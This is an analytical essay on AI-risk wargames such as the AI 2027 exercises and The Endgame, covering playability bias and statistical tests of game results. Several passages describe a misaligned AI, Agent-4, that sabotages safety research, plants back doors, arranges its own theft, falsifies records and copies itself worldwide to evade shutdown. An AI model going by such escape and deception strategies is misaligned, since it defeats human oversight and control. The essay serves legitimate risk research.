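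A human playing Agent-4 can't solve the problem of aligning a successor, and can't easily judge whether Agent-4 could. Players who work on AI safety tend to know how hard the problem looks to humans, and they may play the AI as if it were equally pessimistic. If the AI then refuses to build a successor, it stays at a level where humans have some chance against it. The humans therefore face a weaker opponent than the forecast describes, even though no rule favours them.

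This wouldn't count as playability bias, because it was caused by the players' limits rather than a concession to keep the game going. It may not be a mistake either, since the players might have noticed a real obstacle that the forecast passes over too quickly. Most runs still end with superintelligence, so lasting refusals must be the exception.

Another participant described a run of the same exercise in which the American AI would not work on new capabilities until its developer put people it trusted in charge, though it was still willing to sabotage China's progress. The participant didn't think this run was realistic, because it had started with an optimistic mix of AI values.

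### From the exercise to the forecast

The front page of *AI 2027* says that about 25 tabletop exercises informed the forecast, though another page of the site says more than a dozen. The forecast also drew on trends in computing and benchmark scores, comments from more than a hundred people, and experience working at OpenAI. The team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and started again. Nobody outside the team can tell how much of the final version came from the exercises.

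The AI Futures Project says it benefited from running the exercises because it was "forced to be much more concrete than in usual discussions". For the period from autumn 2027 onward, it had to guess the strategy of AIs more capable than the best humans in most fields, which it compares to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. It could have written only that the AI finds some way to win, but it thought this would lose much of the value of the project.

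This is a good use of an exercise, because a player who has to say what the AI does on a particular day will find gaps in a theory that seemed complete. But the forecast was meant to describe plans that readers could follow, so, like the game, it leaves out strategies that no human has thought of.

The exercises are much weaker as evidence about how often things happen. In Adler's session, a member of the *AI 2027* team facilitated, and AI improved at the pace the forecast had set. If most runs end in superintelligence, that doesn't confirm the pace, because the designers supplied it. The players' choices are less circular as evidence. If people playing the government keep handing power to the leading company, forecasters learn something about how informed people reason under pressure, though real officials may reason differently.

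### The strategies nobody tried

A discussion between a reader and a co-author of *AI 2027* shows what can go wrong when forecasters rely on play to judge what an AI would do. They discuss Agent-4, an AI in the scenario that is secretly working against its developer by the autumn of 2027. Researchers become suspicious when adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety research, as if the AI had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work.

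The forecast has two endings. In one, the company races ahead and the AI takes over. In the other, a committee slows development and locks the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, and Agent-4 doesn't fight back.

The reader asked why not, since Agent-4 runs the company's cybersecurity, knows how its developers look for misalignment, and should therefore see the decision coming. The author had already considered this objection and gave several answers. Agent-4 might be excellent at AI research but poor at office politics. The committee might make its decision where Agent-4 couldn't see it. Trying to escape earlier would have been very risky. And if Agent-4 could talk its way out of trouble, the result would look like the "race" ending, so the objection was about whether the "slowdown" ending was plausible.

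The reader then suggested three fairly low-risk options for Agent-4. It could have hidden a back door in the company's network so that it could escape even after a shutdown. It could have let a competitor steal it in a way that was hard to detect and easy to excuse. Or it could have tried to influence the humans by leaking the misdeeds of its opponents on the committee and giving its supporters better advice.

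The author replied that none of this had happened in their wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. The author accepted that the strategies were plausible but questioned whether the first two were low-risk, and called the objection the best the team had received.

The author was wise to make the point about the wargames tentatively, because a good strategy can easily fail to appear in play. Suppose an AI player has a fixed chance of thinking of a strategy and trying it in each run where it would be useful. The table uses illustrative numbers to show how likely it is that nobody ever tries it. The column for five runs matters because the AI may rarely get into Agent-4's position, where its developers have caught it but not yet acted.

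| Chance that a player tries the strategy in a given run | Chance that nobody tries it in 25 runs | Chance that nobody tries it in 5 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 90% |
| 5% | 28% | 77% |
| 10% | 7% | 59% |
| 20% | Less than 1% | 33% |

If all 25 runs reached a situation where a strategy could be used and no player tried it, that would suggest players seldom think of it. If only five runs reached that situation, even a strategy that one player in five would try could easily go unused.

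The larger problem is that the table shows what people did with half an hour to plan, while the forecasters want to know what Agent-4 would do. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50 per cent estimate that a real Agent-4 would arrange its own theft. If it would, there is perhaps a 20 per cent chance that at least one player in 25 runs would have thought of it and tried it. If it wouldn't, there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody would have tried it anyway. Since nobody did, the forecaster should lower the estimate only to about 46 per cent. The runs would be much stronger evidence if players were nearly certain to find any strategy that Agent-4 would use, but that is implausible for a superhuman AI.

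The design of the exercise may also have steered players away from this idea. China has already stolen the AI when play begins, so an AI player has less reason to arrange another theft. A player who did think of it would have to explain the plan to the facilitator and get it past the person playing China, so even a determined player might prefer something simpler.

A later scenario shows that people could think of it when they had more time. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, developed with help from the AI Futures Project team, starts from the idea that Agent-4 might not "go down without a fight". Agent-4 expects its developers to catch it and plans ahead. It considers copying itself out of the company but keeps that as a last resort, since it would then have few computers, no alibi and no powerful allies. Instead, it allows the next Chinese attempt to steal it to succeed.

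No one notices the theft. Agent-4 forms an alliance with the leading Chinese AI, and the two begin working as one organisation. When the Americans investigate Agent-4, it alters its records and casts suspicion on the rival AI that is testing it. The President eventually orders the company to shut Agent-4 down. But the stolen copies are still running in China, and before the Chinese company fully shuts them down, the AI copies itself to computers around the world.

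This closely resembles the reader's second suggestion and also answers the author's worry about risk, because a Chinese theft would look like China's doing. None of this proves that a real AI would do it. The writers chose to make the AI resist and then worked out how, so its success is partly an assumption. But once people looked for a strategy, they found one that had never come up in play and seemed plausible enough to build a scenario on.

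The passive Agent-4 in the original forecast isn't an example of playability bias. The forecasters first wrote the race ending, which they found most plausible, and then asked what would most likely leave humans in control from the same starting point. Part of their answer was an AI that misses its chance. It would be a mistake to read the slowdown ending as a forecast that Agent-4 would behave this way, and then to cite the wargames in support.

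The evidence is a little better when a strategy does appear in play. Its appearance shows that a person could think of it and that a facilitator found it believable, so developers can start preparing for it. The persuasion campaign in the "Optimal China" run is worth preparing for even if real AIs turn out to be less persuasive than the one in the game.

### The Endgame

The Endgame, a game by D. Scott Phoenix, assigns more people to play the AI, three in all. About 40 players represent AI companies, investors, the public and the American and Chinese governments, mostly in teams of three. Over three rounds, the teams make deals and announce their actions, and a game master decides what happens.

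A game designer who was new to AI safety played an early version in Berkeley and wrote *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, an essay on how to improve it. The essay describes a game with hardly any formal limits. Teams simply announce their actions, such as OpenAI releasing a new model or China launching a cyberattack, and no rule caps how much a team can do in a turn. Phoenix trusted the players to be reasonable and used his own judgement for the rest, because he needed a game that people could learn very quickly.

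This arrangement avoids a cap on actions, which could take away an AI's numerical advantage. The AI team can announce a thousand attacks at once. But the government and company teams have no cap either, so the outcome depends on what the game master will accept. In the Berkeley session, some players weren't sure whether the AI team represented an AI with its own aims or criminals using a powerful model. A game master can't rule consistently on what an AI would do until the players agree on which of these the team represents.

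Three people can probably make better plans than one, and readers of the essay have suggested going much further. But the three have to agree on a plan, and the other players outnumber them by about twelve to one. In a real crisis, the copies of an AI might outnumber the officials.

The need to keep people busy had already changed parts of the game other than the AI. An earlier version included the European Union, but apparently its players had little to do, so Phoenix dropped it. The designer is inclined to do something similar with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Its only aims would be to make chips, perhaps expand abroad, and avoid being destroyed, which wouldn't be much fun to play. The essay suggests keeping TSMC in the game without a player. This is a sensible compromise, but the company would then do only what the game master thought of.

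The designer is unusually frank about the conflict between realism and satisfaction when discussing how the game could be won. One option is to give each team its own victory conditions, with everybody else losing if the AI meets its conditions. The other is to have no victory conditions and just see what happens. The second option seems more scientific, but the designer wants a win state to make the game satisfying to play.

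The designer doesn't want humanity and the AI to be evenly matched from the first turn, however, because that would be "boring and unhelpful as an analog for reality". In the proposed new version, the AI team would mostly watch at first, then gain abilities as companies released better models. These might include cyberattacks, persuasion and eventually control of military units. The other teams wouldn't know exactly what the AI could do. By about the sixth level, it would be almost unstoppable unless the whole world dropped everything to fight it, and possibly even then.

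A game can satisfy both wishes if human teams have a real chance of winning by acting while the AI is weak, and the AI becomes overwhelming later. Such a game would match the designer's picture of the danger, in which humanity loses slowly at first and then suddenly, and would teach players that the early rounds matter most.

It is difficult to decide how quickly the AI should gain its abilities. If it becomes unstoppable in the first round, the human teams cannot win, and if it does so only after the last round, they are never in danger. A designer who wants a satisfying game will be tempted to put the turning point in the middle, whatever they believe about the real pace of AI progress. The two sides could then be about evenly matched over the whole game, even though one side would appear stronger in each round.

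In the essay, the new game is meant to produce data, educate the public and be fun. The author admits that these aims arguably compete but hopes to achieve all three. They would compete most directly over the pace of the AI's growth. An educator might speed it up to make a point, while a researcher would want to set it from the best available forecasts and leave it alone.

The designer could also make the AI faster to keep the game fun for the people playing it. They may not enjoy spending the first hour watching everyone else, so the designer has a reason to let them do some damage sooner than a real AI could.

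## Could the exercises overstate the AI's advantage instead?

An exercise might make the AI too dangerous for reasons other than bored AI players, and a sceptic could build a strong case that many exercises do. The sceptic would argue that people who already fear AI write the scenario, and that they open it just after the AI has gained an ability that many outsiders doubt it will get. A dozen players then stand in for every government, company and security team in the world, and a facilitator who shares the designers' fears decides whether the AI's plans work.

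### Worried designers and a generous opening

Many of the people who design and play these exercises think AI could kill everyone. David Krueger, a former Cambridge professor who helped set up the UK's AI Safety Institute, played in one in Washington. Mattila reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that Krueger thinks human extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course. Insiders are generally anxious. In *What I Saw Around The Curve*, Pariser describes a conference of about 350 AI company leaders, safety campaigners, political advisers and journalists as friendly and "slightly doomy". Organisers of AI exercises recruit from much the same circles.

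A facilitator who expects AI to win will find the AI's plans easier to believe, and players who expect to lose may stop looking for a way to win. But worried players can also help the human side, as the alarmed US government did in the AI Futures Project run that the humans won easily.

An exercise's starting state can decide much of the outcome before play begins. Sceptics doubt that AI will soon take over AI research, but an exercise that opens with a superhuman coder largely assumes it will. RAND's Robot Insurgency likewise assumes that rogue agents have already spread worldwide. Organisers have to make some such assumption to study what happens next, but if the AI then wins, the result shows only what follows from that assumption.

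In the AI Futures Project's scenario, AI also advances sooner than the designers expected. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement from late 2025, three of the forecast's authors give median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for "strong AGI", AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and more cheaply. In their scenario it arrives in 2027, which they still considered plausible. Progress in 2026 may have changed their estimates again. The early date matters little if events would unfold in the same way whenever the superhuman coder appeared. But a government with several more years might have trained staff, passed laws and secured its data centres, and the players start without those preparations.

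### What a dozen people leave out

In Adler's session, one person represented everybody who works on AI safety. Real institutions do a great deal without orders from the top. Security teams patch software, banks freeze odd payments, and engineers notice when a power station behaves strangely. In an exercise, though, a defence usually happens only if a player thinks of it. The person playing the President is probably tired by the fourth hour and has no staff to suggest one.

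Having few players limits how well an exercise can represent the humans' numbers and division of labour, just as it does the AI's, though the AI may lose more. Whether the exercise overstates the AI's advantage depends largely on how the facilitator handles large actions. An AI player can announce a thousand cyberattacks in one sentence, while the defenders would need hours to describe how a thousand security teams would respond.

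Quick rulings can also favour the AI. Suppose its plan has five steps, and the facilitator thinks each has an 80 per cent chance of working once the earlier ones have. The whole plan should succeed about 33 per cent of the time, but a hurried facilitator who announces the more likely result at each step will let it succeed every time. Rolling dice for each step would fix this, although an AI with three such independent plans would still have about a 70 per cent chance of at least one working.

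Exercises also need a dramatic story, because few people would travel to Washington for a four-hour exercise in which the AI worked as intended. In Red Horizon, a Harvard exercise, a player reboots the central computer and the screen shows American nuclear missiles heading for Russia and China, with a clock counting down from fifty seconds. The room "burst into panic", according to the Davis Center's *Race Against AI Inside Red Horizon*. In April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) exercise likewise put participants into "immersive crisis scenarios". The number of disasters in such exercises is therefore no guide to how often AI would cause one. The AI Futures Project reduces this problem by using dice to set the AI's aims, so that they are good in some runs.

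### The Washington exercise

Krueger played in a session that used the *AI 2027* scenario. He remembers a room full of famous AI thinkers and important current and former government officials. The AI went rogue so conspicuously that he calls it the biggest warning the players could have hoped for. They responded by shutting AI down internationally and unplugging all the servers.

They still lost. Locking everything down took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers somewhere.

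Krueger's account dates from about a year after the event and is only a few paragraphs long. It leaves out who facilitated, the dice results, and how anyone decided that a copy had escaped. But it is fairly clear about how the game ended. The players assessed their position and largely agreed that the AI could *probably* outmanoeuvre everybody else and expand its power, perhaps by manipulating people, hacking into systems, or doing something they would never think of.

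The defeat was therefore a judgement the players reached together after play had stopped. By Krueger's account, nobody played out the AI's return, so the AI player did not have to say whom it would manipulate first, and the government players had no chance to catch it.

The players had good grounds for the first half of their judgement, that a copy would survive. Michael Vermeer, who assessed the options for RAND, concludes that shutting down the internet is unlikely to be fully effective because the network has so many redundant parts. He is also doubtful about using a high-altitude nuclear explosion to destroy electronics, since nobody knows how much equipment would survive. But hiding is much easier than taking over the world. An AI reduced to a few computers has lost most of its copies and nearly all of its capacity for research. It keeps its skill and can wait for people to build new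 data centres, but it has to get from there to global control unnoticed while every government is looking for it.

Krueger held a similar view outside the game, writing in an online discussion that people can't stop a rogue AI on the loose from improving itself or taking over "unless we can track down or contain all the copies". He may be right, but if most of the players arrived with this belief, their agreement at the end adds very little evidence for it. Sceptical players could have stopped at the same point, with the same AI on the same few computers, and recorded a human victory.

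### Did the players switch off their best defenders?

Krueger thinks the shutdown may have hurt the players, because they had also unplugged every AI that could have competed with the rogue one. He argues that what a rogue AI could do depends critically on what opposes it.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives a well-known argument for keeping other AIs running. He credits an earlier version to Jessica Taylor. Suppose a misaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and 99 groups of humans control 1 per cent each. If each group can gain influence as effectively as the AI can, then by symmetry each should end up with as much influence as the AI, and humans would keep about 99 per cent of the total. If the AI finds a brilliant strategy, the human groups can "steal" it by doing the same.

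People can't copy a superintelligence's strategy by themselves. They need AIs of roughly equal ability on their side, and the players in Washington had none left. The rogue AI may have been one of many before the shutdown, but afterwards it was the only advanced AI still running, even though it had only a few computers.

However, Krueger has doubts about relying on AI defenders, which would have to be clever enough and free enough to fight. If humans allow only AIs that carry out simple orders, such as shooting a particular robot, they may lose to an opponent that plans its whole campaign at superhuman speed. But giving the defenders that much freedom means handing power to AI, and perhaps building ever stronger AIs in case another rogue is hiding somewhere. He also thinks Christiano's picture assumes that humans control a perfectly aligned AI, which never has to worry that the AIs it builds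 will turn on it. Krueger says "Sounds dodgy" about what he describes as Christiano's hope that, if the fighting got bad enough, the aligned AI could store people's minds on a computer until it was over.

The symmetry can also fail when one side has more to lose. Suppose a war with the rogue AI has a 40 per cent chance of ruining the planet, and the humans' AIs would win otherwise. If people value victory at 100, life under the rogue AI at 70 and a ruined planet at 0, fighting is worth 60 to them and surrender 70, so they should surrender even though they could win. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a related worry that, in the long run, good values may compete badly against "locust-like" ones that aim only at growth and power.

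At the conference Pariser attended, the journalist Timothy B. Lee defended a version of the idea that doesn't need perfectly aligned AIs. In a debate with the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, he argued that intelligence alone isn't enough to take over a chaotic world, and that other vigilant AIs, perhaps slightly less intelligent, would try to stop any AI that attempted it. Pariser found this compelling and came away expecting billions or trillions of AIs with different goals, more like a society than a single mind.

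An exercise with one rogue AI and no others leaves all of this out, which could greatly exaggerate the danger. But rival AIs might also make a deal at the humans' expense, as Agent-4 and its Chinese counterpart do in the later scenario. The players in Washington had just watched one AI go rogue and may have been unable to tell which of the others would follow, so unplugging everything was reasonable, even if it removed some useful allies.

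### Does intelligence turn into power so easily?

The most developed case against the assumptions behind these exercises is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet did, and to spread over decades. They think talk of superintelligence confuses intelligence with power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. Humans became powerful through their tools, and those tools now include AI. They therefore compare an AI with people who have AI to help them.

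"AI as Normal Technology" (2025) argues that machines can far outperform humans at chess but at few real tasks. It predicts that AI will not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. It gives little weight to experiments in which an AI persuades someone to give a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity anyway, so these experiments are weak evidence of whether an AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous.

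If they are right about persuasion, the AIs in the "Optimal China" run won largely by a method that would work much less well in reality, as one player also suspected.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to obstruct a misaligned AI. A company would try a new system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. A robot that stole paperclips because somebody had told it to hurry would soon be sent back for repair. Operators can limit each system to the access it needs and install automatic cut-offs like those that halt stock trading. They see an AI that deceives its testers as an engineering problem, and developers can use other AIs to help catch it.

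The *AI 2027* team replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They see no reason why human ability should be the limit of persuasion, and argue that someone who had never left their village could not have predicted a speaker as charismatic as Ronald Reagan. They also think caution in hospitals and courts is irrelevant, because the adopters who matter most in their scenario are AI companies, politicians and the military. They accept that monitoring and access limits work on AIs close to human level, but think these measures would be inadequate against a superintelligence, like relying on a secure web connection when Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, wants to kill you.

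Narayanan and Kapoor answered in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that this mostly doesn't address their argument. The limits they have in mind lie outside the AI, in organisations, laws and the physical world, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. They add that keeping AI under control without first aligning it doesn't seem particularly hard.

But much of this dispute concerns the starting state. In the joint statement, both sides agree that the world would not be normal at all if somebody developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed, or at least stopped being useful. They think such an AI could only come from long experience in the real world, so no company will build one in a laboratory in 2027. If a designer assumes that a company has done so anyway, the scenario falls outside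 what Narayanan and Kapoor's essay covers best. They also deliberately excluded military AI from the essay.

Their argument about slow adoption is also weaker against an AI that has already escaped human control. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI before causing harm. They were writing about human attackers, but the same would be true of a rogue AI. The outcome then depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and they want governments to invest in defence. Exercises that give the humans no AI of their own can't test this.

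*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, argues that AIs of roughly human ability could win through numbers and resources. Someone who accepts this argument could agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about persuasion and still expect the humans to lose. They would want the facilitator to ask how the AI got its computers, money and factories, rather than how it persuaded the general.

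### Do the two kinds of error cancel out?

Weakening both the AI and the humans in an exercise does not necessarily make the result about right. The table sorts the main distortions by probable cause.

| Feature of the exercise | Likely effect | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Equal turns and limits on actions | Understates the AI | Playability |
| A human invents the AI's plans | Understates the AI | The limits of human imagination |
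| The story needs a crisis | Overstates how often AI goes wrong | Playability |
| A few players stand in for whole institutions | Understates human defences | Playability |
| The facilitator waves through each likely step | Overstates the AI | Playability, through lack of time |
| Nobody plays defensive AIs | Understates defences, if such AIs would be loyal | Playability or the designers' beliefs |
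| The AI begins with a disputed ability | Overstates the AI, if the sceptics are right | The designers' beliefs |

Concessions to playability appear on both sides, so the bias they create can't be purely pro-human. The AI's disputed starting ability is a separate issue, because a designer who includes a superhuman coder may sincerely expect one to exist. If no such AI ever appears, that forecast was wrong, and removing every concession to playability would not have corrected it.

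There is also no reason to expect the errors to be the same size. The need for a story mostly affects whether a crisis happens, while turns and action limits affect who wins it. Both may have handicapped the AI in Washington, since it misbehaved so openly that the players knew at once they had to act. A rogue AI makes for a good session, but one that planned well would presumably have kept quiet longer.

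Players can learn the wrong lesson from an exercise even when its errors cancel in the final result. Suppose designers believe there is a 30 per cent chance that an AI goes rogue, and an 80 per cent chance that it takes over if it does, which makes the overall chance of a takeover 24 per cent. To make a good story, they have the AI go rogue in 80 per cent of runs. Because they have also slowed it down, it takes over in only 30 per cent of those. The exercise therefore also ends in a takeover 24 per cent of the time.

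An official now has to choose between better safety testing, which would cut the chance that an AI goes rogue by 10 percentage points, and a better emergency plan, which would cut a rogue AI's chance of winning by 10 points. Given the designers' beliefs, testing lowers the risk of a takeover by 8 points and the emergency plan lowers it by 3. In the exercise, testing lowers the risk by 3 points and the plan lowers it by 8, so an official relying on the exercise would fund the plan.

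## How could anyone tell whether an exercise understates the AI?

Because errors can cancel in the final result, a critic needs to know more than how often the AI wins. Four tests could help:

1. Compare the results with forecasts that the designers wrote down beforehand.
2. Change one rule, such as the number of actions the AI gets, and compare many runs of the two versions.
3. Ask outside experts to list strategies an AI might use, and count how many the rules permit.
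4. Compare the abilities the AI has at each stage with those that researchers have measured in real AI systems.

### Writing the forecast down

Playability bias is a gap between an exercise's results and its designers' beliefs, so nobody can measure it unless the designers record those beliefs in a forecast. A useful forecast describes the starting state, defines an AI victory and gives the probability of one by a certain date. If dice set the AI's goals, the designers need a separate probability for the runs in which it is misaligned. They should write the forecast before the first test run, because after twenty sessions they may struggle to separate their beliefs about the world from what they have seen in the exercise.

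Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives an example from a related field. In January 2026 she forecast how long a software task the best AI could complete half the time by the end of the year, measuring length by how long a human expert would take. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20 per cent chance each of less than about 15 and more than about 40. By early March METR, the AI evaluation nonprofit where Cotra now works, had put a new model at about 12 hours, up from about five for the previous leader. She concluded that her forecast was much too conservative. The new measurement was rough, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but because she had published her numbers, anyone could check them against it.

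Before anyone plays, the designers of an AI exercise could write down how likely they think a misaligned AI is to take control in reality and in the game. If they put it at 90 per cent in reality but 60 per cent in the game, because they have slowed the AI down, they have estimated a playability bias of 30 percentage points. If the AI then wins only half of a long series of runs, the 10-point gap between the game forecast and the result needs a separate explanation.

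Forecasts also go out of date. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) revised the AI Futures Project's views on when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team in the world without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given a 50 per cent chance of this happening before 2029. Now they all thought it would probably happen in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed AI down. A change of mind like this could look like bias, so a critic should compare an exercise with what its designers believed when they set the rules.

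### What a few runs can show

If the AI wins none of four runs, the result is still compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 0 to about 60 per cent, based on a 95 per cent confidence interval. An AI with a true win rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)⁴ chance of losing all four runs. This chance falls to 2.5 per cent, the usual cut-off at each end of the interval, when *p* is about 60 per cent.

| Runs, with no AI victories | 95 per cent interval for the AI's true win rate |
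|---|---|
| 4 | 0 to 60% |
| 10 | 0 to 31% |
| 30 | 0 to 12% |
| 100 | 0 to 4% |

Whether four runs are enough depends on the designers' forecast. If they expected the AI to win 90 per cent of the time, four defeats in a row would be a one-in-10,000 event, and they should conclude that their exercise doesn't match their beliefs. If they expected it to win half the time, there would be a one-in-16 chance of four defeats by luck.

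### Changing one rule

A forecast can reveal a gap without showing which rule caused it. To find out how much a cap on actions weakens the AI, organisers could write two versions of an exercise that differ only in the cap, and toss a coin to decide which version each group plays.

This test requires many runs. Suppose the AI's true win rate is 50 per cent with the cap and 70 per cent without it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the organisers need about 93 runs of each version, or 186 in all. At four hours and 8 to 14 people a run, as in the AI Futures Project's exercise, that would take 744 hours of play and roughly 1,500 to 2,600 places to fill. RAND has run enough simulations to suggest that a large organisation could manage that many, but its format doesn't produce a winner to count.

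Large effects take far fewer runs to detect. In the toy example of an AI with many independent plans, raising the cap from three plans to twenty increased its chance of success from 27 to 88 per cent if nobody ever noticed a failure. About ten runs of each version would probably reveal that difference. If people noticed 30 per cent of failures, the chance rose only from 20 to 27 per cent, and the organisers would need roughly 600 runs of each version. They wouldn't know in advance how large the effect was, so a small experiment that found no difference would rule out only a very large effect.

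Organisers could record more than who won, such as how many turns the AI went undetected or what share of the world's computing power it held at the end. These measures distinguish a narrow defeat from a heavy one, so organisers usually need fewer runs to tell whether an exercise understates the AI.

Even a perfect experiment would show only how much the cap matters, and the organisers would still have to decide which version was more realistic. Booth similarly says that insights from wargames in general should carry over only to situations with the same realities as the game. If a real AI could act thousands of times a day, a result from the capped version might not carry over at all.

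The main published accounts of Intelligence Rising, RAND's *Day After* series and the AI Futures Project's exercise include neither a comparison with written forecasts nor an experiment that changes one rule. Someone may have tried one elsewhere, or without publishing it. The closest example is the pair of AI Futures Project runs that differed mainly in which government was worried about AI.

### Why thirty runs may be worth eight

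All these calculations assume that runs are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the next beyond what the rules imply. Runs with the same facilitator usually aren't independent. A facilitator who doesn't believe an AI could persuade a general to do anything will reject plans that depend on it in all ten of their sessions, and those ten rejections provide little more evidence than one.

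The standard statistical correction for this is to divide the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, which gives the effective number of runs. Here *m* is the number of runs each facilitator handles, and ρ measures how alike one facilitator's runs are, from 0 (the facilitator makes no difference) to 1 (all of a facilitator's runs end the same way). Suppose three facilitators handle ten runs each and ρ is 0.3, an invented but plausible figure. The divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7, so the 30 runs carry about as much information as eight independent ones. If the AI won none of them, its true win rate could still be as high as 37 per cent, compared with 12 per cent if all 30 runs were independent.

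Organisers can avoid much of this problem when comparing two versions of a rule by having every facilitator run both versions equally often. A strict facilitator will then hold the AI back in both, so the effect of the strictness will largely cancel out. But if one facilitator runs all the capped games and another runs all the uncapped ones, nobody can separate the effect of the cap from that of the facilitator.

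Players can cause the same problem. If they come from one circle of friends and have heard how the last session ended, they may all try the same thing.

### Experimental wargames

Some researchers already design wargames as experiments. In *Wargames as Data*, Reddie, Booth and colleagues (2023) note that policymakers want good data about cyber conflict, but very little exists at the strategic level. Analysts can fill such a gap with synthetic data, which they generate rather than observe, and the designer's trilemma describes the trade-offs in getting that data from a game. Lakkaraju, Reinhardt and colleagues describe a "complexity-scarcity gap" in the study of international crises, where there are too few cases for statistics and the causes are too complex for theory. They suggest running many games with human players and using the results to build new models of conflict and test existing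 ones.

The gap is wider for AI catastrophes because there are no past cases to study. That makes synthetic data more attractive, but it also means there is nothing to check the data against.

An experiment on a more conventional crisis shows what such a study involves. For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national security experts and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the US President during a simulated confrontation near the Taiwan Strait between an American carrier group and many small Chinese militia vessels.

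In the first move, teams recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied whether teams were told that the weapon's accuracy was high or low, and whether its crew had high or low training. In the second move, every team learned that the President had used the weapon, regardless of what the team had advised, and that it had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The researchers also randomized whether China then tried to escalate or to keep the status quo. Across both moves, teams could choose from 21 actions, ranging from diplomacy to invasion.

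Only China's posture affected what the teams did. The weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect.

In an earlier version of the study, with 107 of these experts in 21 teams, Lamparth and colleagues saw signs that the weapon's accuracy mattered too, but the result was not statistically significant. With 48 teams, they no longer report this tendency. Many AI exercises have had fewer than 21 runs, and their organisers could easily mistake a similar pattern for a finding.

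The design tests three yes-or-no treatments on 48 teams. Each of the eight combinations has only about six teams, but each treatment can be tested by comparing roughly 24 teams with the other 24. An AI exercise could vary the AI's action cap, the length of a turn and the amount of warning in the same way, in a single set of runs. But with 24 teams on each side, researchers can reliably detect only a large change, such as from 50 per cent of teams choosing an action to about 87 per cent, so the accuracy of the weapon may well have had a small effect that the experiment could not reliably detect.

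The researchers kept the teams comparable by not letting what a team did in the first move change the second. An exercise about containing an AI can't do this, because it is only a contest if the players' early choices matter. After a turn or two, every run would be in a different situation, so the results would be noisier and the exercise would need more runs.

Language models could play many games cheaply. Lamparth and colleagues also had three OpenAI models simulate whole teams, with 80 games for each set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the humans did, but GPT-4o, a more capable model, did so for only nine. Telling the models that every player was a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference. These models are old, and newer ones may imitate people better. But when one model simulates every player, its biases could affect all 80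 games, just as one facilitator's could.

### Asking outsiders what the AI could try

A critic can learn a lot without running the exercise. Several experts in computer security, politics and AI could each list ways a misaligned AI might gain power from the exercise's starting state. They would do this before seeing the rules, so that the rules don't influence their lists. Two people who didn't design the exercise could then separately judge which of the listed strategies the rules permit.

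They would have to check which strategies the AI has enough time and actions to carry out, as well as which ones the rules forbid. Suppose the experts list 40 strategies and the rules ban ten, leaving 30. If 18 of those take longer than the exercise lasts or need more actions than the AI gets, the AI can use only 12.

Records of earlier runs would show what became of those 12, and each outcome suggests a different cause.

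| What happens to a strategy on the list | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The rules ban it | A design choice, perhaps for the sake of playability |
| The rules permit it, but the AI lacks the turns or actions to finish it | The schedule or the action cap |
| An AI player tries it and the facilitator rejects it | The facilitator's judgement, or too little time to hear the plan |
| No AI player ever tries it | The players' imagination, or too little time to think |

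A reader of *AI 2027* proposed a theft for Agent-4. It would probably fall in the last row because, as far as anyone outside the project can tell, no rule prevented it.

An organiser could give the same ten written plans to three facilitators, ask each separately whether the plans would work, and see how often they agree. This small trial would take an afternoon and would also give a rough idea of how similar one facilitator's runs are likely to be. The organiser could then give them the plans again, with an hour to consider each one, to see how many they had rejected only because they were in a hurry.

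The experts should list human defences as well. If the rules permit most of the attacks but few of the ways that banks, engineers and security teams would respond, the exercise may overstate the AI.

A raw count of strategies can mislead, because one excellent strategy may matter more than thirty poor ones. Asking the experts to rate each strategy's chance of success would help, although they may disagree widely. This test can find strategies that the exercise's format excludes, but not those that only a superintelligence would think of.

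### Comparing the exercise's AI with real ones

Many exercises give the AI a particular level of ability on a particular date, and researchers now measure some of the same abilities in real systems. In April 2027, people can check whether real AI has reached the level at which the AI Futures Project's exercise opens. Such checks may show that an exercise overstated or understated the AI. Intelligence Rising used a deliberately hurried schedule, for example, but real AI progress caught up with it.

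The best-known measure of skill is METR's time horizon, which Cotra was forecasting. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR fits a curve relating a task's length to the AI's chance of completing it, and that the horizon is the length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

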